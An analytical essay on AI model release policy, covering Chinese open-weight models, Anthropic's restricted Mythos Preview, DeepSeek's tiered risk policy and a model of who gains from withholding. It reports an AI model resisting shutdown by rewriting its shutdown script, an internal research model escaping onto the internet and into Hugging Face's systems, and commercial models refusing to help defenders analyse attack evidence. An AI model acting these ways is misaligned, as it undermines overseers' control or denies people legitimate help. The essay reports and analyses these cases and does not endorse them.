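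Customers who need models close to the frontier depend on new versions, though not necessarily from one company. If DeepSeek stopped publishing weights, they could move to Kimi or GLM. Beijing would have real leverage over them only if it could stop all Chinese developers from publishing and no other country offered a good substitute.

Hosting and hardware create stronger ties than published weights do. Chan (2026) told Congress that China's approach covers everything from chips and computing to models and applications. In 2025, Alibaba opened or announced data centres in Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand, South Korea and Mexico. China's main planning agency has signed AI cooperation agreements with at least eight countries since March 2025. A ministry that keeps its data on Alibaba's cloud and trains its staff on Alibaba's tools would find it expensive to leave. But Alibaba could build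 such ties with closed models too, and customers can run published Chinese weights on American clouds.

Colville and colleagues do describe one diplomatic gain. They write that African leaders at a September 2024 summit accepted China's vision of AI security in exchange for help with building AI capacity. That was four months before R1's release, and such a deal is closer to bargaining than to soft power, which works through attraction.

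A better candidate for soft power is the Little Tech Association's appeal to Washington not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. American companies were lobbying their own government for something that suited Beijing, apparently without China asking them to. But they wanted cheap models, and there is no sign that they had come to admire China.

### When governments threaten access

Ng thinks the June order against Claude Fable 5 damaged America's soft power by pushing many governments toward open weights. The Washington think tank CEPA similarly contrasts Chinese models that a country can run for itself with American ones whose terms Washington can change at any time.

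This is plausible, but no poll seems to have measured it. Pew's survey ended in May, too early to show the effect. The order may also have done more to make governments want their own models than to make them like China.

China's draft export rules have caused similar worry among startups and research institutions abroad that had come to depend on Chinese models, according to Thorbecke in The Straits Times in October. Those users had less to fear than Fable's customers, since the draft would not restrict weights already published and would automatically license new open releases. Chinese models still handled about half the tokens on OpenRouter in late November, so users were not obviously rushing to leave.

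A loss of trust would be slow to show up in usage, though, because people can keep using a model while they look for a replacement. Governments' plans may be a better indicator. A South Korean official cited China's move toward export controls when explaining why South Korea needed a strong model of its own. If Beijing refuses or delays one of the automatic licenses, more governments will probably decide that they need their own models too.

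## When do safety concerns lead a developer to hold a model back?

A company that profits from keeping its weights closed can easily give safety as the reason. Its claim is easier to test when withholding a model works against its interests. In April 2026, Anthropic refused to sell most customers access to its strongest model because the model was so good at hacking. In December, DeepSeek, which publishes its best models, set out what would make it stop publishing them.

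### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Hackers can use such flaws to crash a program, steal data or take over a machine. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model found nearly all of these vulnerabilities without human guidance, and it often worked out how to exploit them too.

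Anthropic warned that attackers with such a model could make cyberattacks much more frequent and destructive. It therefore started Project Glasswing, which gave access first to organizations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. The 11 outside launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations joined them. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Participants used the model as a hosted service, so Anthropic could still end their access.

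Anthropic said it didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It wanted to develop safeguards that block the most dangerous answers, try them on a less capable model, and then sell Mythos-class models to everyone.

By early June, participants had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 9 June, the company put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale with extra safeguards, so ordinary customers waited 63 days for a model with these abilities. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocks.

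### How large was the jump in hacking ability?

Anthropic had little reason to restrict Mythos Preview if it was no better at hacking than models already on sale, and most outsiders couldn't check whether it was. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI critic Marcus quotes a sceptic who suspected Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden". Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, called the reaction "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could do similar things.

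Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and distinguishes the skill of finding a vulnerability from that of exploiting it, which means working out an input that uses the flaw to break in.

Epoch combined about fifteen exploitation benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had judged the two models equal because they used results from an early version of Mythos Preview or from tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

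The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 large organizations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for a huge search at the time, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview mainly raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

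In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had early access, also reported a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. The technology journalist Quinn reported that AISI couldn't determine whether the model could break into well-defended systems.

Anthropic's central claim therefore holds for exploitation, the skill an attacker needs to turn a known flaw into damage. A general release still might not have been a disaster. No disaster followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5, although that model was worse at hacking than Anthropic's.

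### DeepSeek's risk policy

DeepSeek can't manage a published model the way Anthropic managed Mythos Preview, partly because the safety filters on DeepSeek's servers aren't included in the download. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it decides which models to release. The policy covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control, which includes models that copy or improve themselves on their own.

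In each area, DeepSeek checks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether safeguards can reduce the danger enough. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the tendency matters because a model that can deceive people may seldom try to.

DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight models and with the leading models that other companies offer only through controlled access. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that the company makes this comparison separately for each risk, so an overall benchmark ranking doesn't decide the outcome.

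| Level in one risk area | Compared with other models | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | The model passes the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the best open-weight model, below the closed frontier | DeepSeek analyzes how near the model comes to a red line, applies safeguards, considers a staged release and gets its ethics committee's approval |
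| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | The red-line analysis must also show a documented safety margin |

A red line marks an outcome too harmful to accept. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

When DeepSeek is considering publishing a model, it tests the model without the filters that protect its hosted service. ChinaTechNews reported that Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, recently found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them. DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation itself, according to 智东西.

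DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that they come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that the committee may invite outside experts. DeepSeek also keeps the staff who evaluate a model separate from those who manage its release. But the committee members and these staff all work for a company that Liang controls, so the committee is less independent than an outside regulator would be.

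The policy also leaves a lot to judgment. It sets no numerical limits, so two companies could follow the same rules and reach different decisions about the same model. DeepSeek also hasn't promised to publish its full analysis when it finds a safety margin.

### A model with three different levels

Suppose DeepSeek scores a new model from 0 to 100 in each area, with higher scores for more dangerous abilities. The numbers are invented.

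| Risk area | New model | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 30 | 40 | 65 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 20 | 35 | 50 | L1 |
| Manipulation | 55 | 50 | 70 | L2 |
| Cyberattacks | 72 | 45 | 70 | L3 |

The new model is slightly better at cyberattacks than any model its competitors offer. An overall ranking would still make it look safe to publish, because the model averages 44, far below the closed models' 64.

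Although the model passes easily in biology, DeepSeek has to meet the L3 condition for cyberattacks before it can publish anything. It must also complete the L2 steps for manipulation. The same weights produce the biology and hacking abilities, so everyone who downloaded the model would get both.

Offering hosted access is a separate decision from releasing the weights. On its own servers, DeepSeek can block requests for working attacks, watch for suspicious accounts and shut the model down. If those measures reduce the risk in all four areas to an acceptable level, it can sell access without releasing the weights. It could also train a version that is worse at hacking and repeat the process with it. If the filters were easy to get around, DeepSeek might have to withhold hosted access as well.

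In this example, DeepSeek would sell a filtered service and keep the weights, roughly as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But Anthropic never publishes Claude's weights, so a safety problem affects only who gets access to its models and with what safeguards.

### Risk tests of gpt-oss and Kimi K3

OpenAI used a harsher test before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. It tried to retrain the model to be more dangerous, since anyone with the weights could do the same.

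OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss on hacking contests and on tasks related to creating biological threats, and let it browse the web for the biology tasks. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "high" risk level for both biology and cyberattacks. The retrained model may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models. OpenAI took these results as support for publishing gpt-oss. Publishing also suited the company commercially, since it was about to launch GPT-5.

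This kind of test depends on the skill and budget of the people who run it. OpenAI knows its own models better than almost anyone, so few attackers could have retrained gpt-oss more effectively at the time. But retraining methods improve, and people can apply the better methods to the weights they already have.

Two government bodies, Britain's AISI and America's CAISI, tested Kimi K3 and published their results on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the hosted model and four days before it published the weights. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real vulnerabilities in the engine that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, and a simulated company network that an AI agent has to attack in 32 steps (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

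| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Vulnerabilities exploited fully enough to run the attacker's own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The 76% comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so ordinary customers would get less help with the attacks from those models. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting them.

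K3 completed the entire network attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. No one was defending the simulated network, so the result is weak evidence of how K3 would perform against a well-run bank.

Under DeepSeek's policy, Moonshot's K3 would have been rated L2 for cyberattacks, because it beat the best open-weight model but not the closed ones. Moonshot would have needed a red-line analysis, safeguards and a committee's approval. It may have done something similar in private. It published K3 on schedule, under a license with stricter payment terms than K2's.

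These results also suggest that no open-weight model's hacking ability would yet have triggered DeepSeek's strictest level. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that the best open-weight models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap closes, DeepSeek will have to decide whether to withhold a model it would otherwise publish.

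### When does withholding help defenders?

AISI describes the gap between the best closed models and those available to everyone as time for defenders with access to prepare. But many defenders lack access, and some attackers may get it another way. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* models how long each group waits for an adequate substitute after a developer restricts a model. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and large criminal groups, get one at rate $\lambda_S$ per year, by stealing the weights, distilling the model or using a rival's. Defenders get one at rate $\lambda_D$. For a group with rate $\lambda$, the average wait is $1/\lambda$ years, and the chance that it is still waiting after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$.

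To compare the groups over the long run, the model adds up the time each one has the ability and gives less weight to later years. With a discount rate $\rho$, the total is

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\rho(\lambda_i+\rho)}.$$

This total increases with $\lambda_i$, so restriction gives adversaries more of this weighted time than defenders exactly when

$$\lambda_S > \lambda_D.$$

The paper's baseline uses $\lambda_S = 0.95$, $\lambda_D = 0.70$ and $\rho = 0.35$, which gives totals of 2.09 for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders. Restriction therefore leaves adversaries slightly ahead in this baseline. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

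Immediate release gives the ability to everyone who would still have been waiting. After one year, using the baseline rates:

| Group | Average wait under restriction | Has a substitute within a year | Gain from immediate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50 points |
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 61% | 39 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | Very long | About 0% | About 100 points |

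Release gives the most to opportunistic attackers, who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but wouldn't go to much trouble for it. Release may therefore do more harm than good even when $\lambda_S$ is greater than $\lambda_D$.

A developer has to weigh the gains to each group. Suppose full access prevents harm worth 3 when defenders have it, but causes harm worth 2 when sophisticated adversaries have it and 0.5 when opportunists do. Publishing adds another 0.2 of harm because no one can undo it. Release then prevents harm of $3 \times 0.497 = 1.49$ and causes $2 \times 0.387 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.47$, so it is barely worthwhile. If opportunists cause harm worth 0.6, withholding is better.

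The rates at which adversaries and defenders get substitutes can also favor withholding from the start. If the rate is 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 3.7 times as much to the adversaries' chances as to the defenders'.

Project Glasswing resembles another option in the paper, which is to give selected defenders a head start before public release. The head start works only if they install their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the release. If defenders finish at rate $\mu$ and the developer waits $\tau$ years, the chance of this is

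$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda_S)\tau}\right).$$

With slow defenders ($\mu = 0.5$), fast adversaries ($\lambda_S = 4$) and a one-year wait, the chance is 11%, and waiting forever would raise it only to 11.1%. Finding 10,000 flaws in two months therefore offers limited reassurance. The flaws remain dangerous until maintainers fix them and users install the fixes, and the number found doesn't measure how many have been fixed or how many users have installed the fixes.

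The paper also compares four policies over 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards is best in 44% of them, giving defenders a head start in 31%, permanent restriction in 18%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares aren't probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. With wider ranges, permanent restriction is best in 32% of cases.

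Restrictions can delay defenders. After the July 2026 attack on its systems, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 only because leading commercial models had refused to analyze the evidence, which contained real attack commands. About three months later, Anthropic introduced access levels for security professionals. These might help in a similar case, but only if the company under attack had already signed up.

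### What did caution cost the developers?

Safety claims can be good advertising, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also telling investors and customers that the model is powerful.

Protecting revenue is a poor explanation for the restrictions on Mythos Preview, which cost Anthropic sales. Marketing is harder to rule out, since the announcement got a lot of attention and put the model in the hands of some of the world's largest companies. The costs of several decisions can help:

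| Decision | What the developer gave up | What else it may have gained |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, April–June 2026 | Nine weeks of general sales; up to $100 million in free use | Publicity, ties to large customers, less demand on its chips |
| OpenAI postponed gpt-oss, July 2025 | A few weeks on a free model | A release just before GPT-5 |
| OpenAI paused training of its best models, September 2026 | 11 days of frontier training | Better security for its own systems |
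| Anthropic postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 | About two months against its rivals | Little that is obvious, apart from reputation |
| DeepSeek published its risk policy, December 2026 | Staff time; no known release so far | Reassurance for officials and foreign customers |

Project Glasswing's $100 million in credits cost Anthropic less than that, because the figure is based on the prices it charges customers. Anthropic pays only for the computing behind the credits that participants use. After the credits run out, Mythos Preview costs $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, more than eight times Moonshot's price for Kimi K3. A model that expensive may need a lot of chips, in which case Anthropic might have struggled to serve everyone in April anyway.

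Anthropic's training delay is stronger evidence of a safety motive. 刘 reports that the company postponed the first stage of training to gain time for better safeguards. The delay protects no existing sales and gives OpenAI and Google time to catch up or pull ahead. Anthropic may also have had technical reasons, but a company that only wanted attention could have issued another warning and kept training.

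OpenAI's pause is weaker evidence because it followed an incident in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. Any company would want to fix such a problem, if only to protect its own systems.

DeepSeek's policy is too new to have hurt the company much. It will first be seriously tested when one of DeepSeek's models reaches L3 and a competitor is about to publish something similar.

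Even a developer that is honest about safety may withhold too much or too little because the decision favors its own interests. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that a company earns money from restricting access but doesn't suffer the losses of defenders who go without the model. Likewise, a company that gains users by publishing a model may not suffer the harm from attacks on other people.

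### Keeping a model inside the company

A developer could go further than Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and give no outsiders access at all. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

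OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

The attack on Hugging Face supports Anthropic's reply. OpenAI's investigation identified an internal research model as the main cause. OpenAI had been testing the model's hacking skills with reduced safeguards when the model and other agents got onto the internet and into Hugging Face's systems. No customer had ever used the model. Keeping it internal had prevented outsiders from misusing it but couldn't stop it from acting on its own.

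Internal use can be riskier than a restricted release in some ways. Staff may give a model access to the company's code and computers that outside customers don't have, and they may test it with its safeguards off. Outside researchers can't examine the model, and someone could steal its weights. But a company can withdraw a model from its own staff more easily than from millions of customers.

A company that withholds a model gives up direct sales, but it can still use the model internally to write code, do research and train cheaper models that it does sell. If the model speeds up the company's own work enough, keeping it from competitors could be worth more than selling it. Pausing the model's training or internal use would be a bigger sacrifice and better evidence that the company was worried. The same is true of pausing cryptography research, which the National Security Agency reportedly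 asked both companies to do.

### Can the permitted risk rise with each release?

DeepSeek sets its levels by comparison with other models, which keep improving. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 45 for hacking and DeepSeek publishes one at 50 after an L2 review. A competitor with no such policy then publishes a model at 55. DeepSeek's next model scores 54, which is below the best open-weight model, so it counts as L1 and needs neither a red-line analysis nor the committee's approval. Before the competitor's release, the same score would have required both.

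The upper boundary also moves as closed models improve. The hypothetical model that scored 72 for cyberattacks was at L3 because the best closed model scored 70. Once closed models reach 90, the same model falls to L2, even though it is still just as good at hacking.

There is a good argument for comparing a new model with those already available. If people can already download a model that scores 55, publishing another that scores 54 gives attackers almost nothing new, and withholding it deprives defenders and customers of something useful. But each developer can make this argument in turn. Even if every release adds little to the one before, after ten of them anyone can download a model that no developer would have been willing to publish at the start.

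Fixed red lines can stop a dangerous model from passing just because rival models are dangerous too, if developers apply them to every model. DeepSeek's policy requires a red-line analysis at L2 and L3. It doesn't require one at L1, on the assumption that a model weaker than one already public needs less scrutiny, though L1 models still have to pass a safety assessment.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) relies more on fixed limits. Concordia AI wrote it with Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.2. It uses red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines as early warnings, and it recommends stricter capability limits for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer can't add safeguards after publication. It also considers how well society can withstand an attack. A level of hacking skill that is dangerous today may do less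 damage once defenders have repaired their software. Such repairs give developers a better reason to accept more capable models over time than a rival's release does, because the release leaves the software just as vulnerable.

The framework leaves out loss of control because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes that risk worse. Concordia's own shutdown test is a reason to reconsider, because the DeepSeek model interfered with its shutdown more than three times as often without the provider's filters as with them.

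If one developer stops at a fixed limit while others publish stronger models, attackers can use those models instead. The cautious developer then loses customers without preventing much harm, and will be tempted to raise its limit. Fixed limits therefore work best when every developer near the frontier follows them, which would probably require the US and Chinese governments to enforce them.

DeepSeek's policy has one check on gradual increases in risk. When its staff estimate a risk, they must record the model's cumulative contribution as well as how much it adds to the risk from existing models. If they take this requirement seriously, they could object to a release that looks harmless next to the previous one. Outsiders may struggle to tell whether they take it seriously, because DeepSeek has promised to publish its main reasons for each release but not the full analysis.
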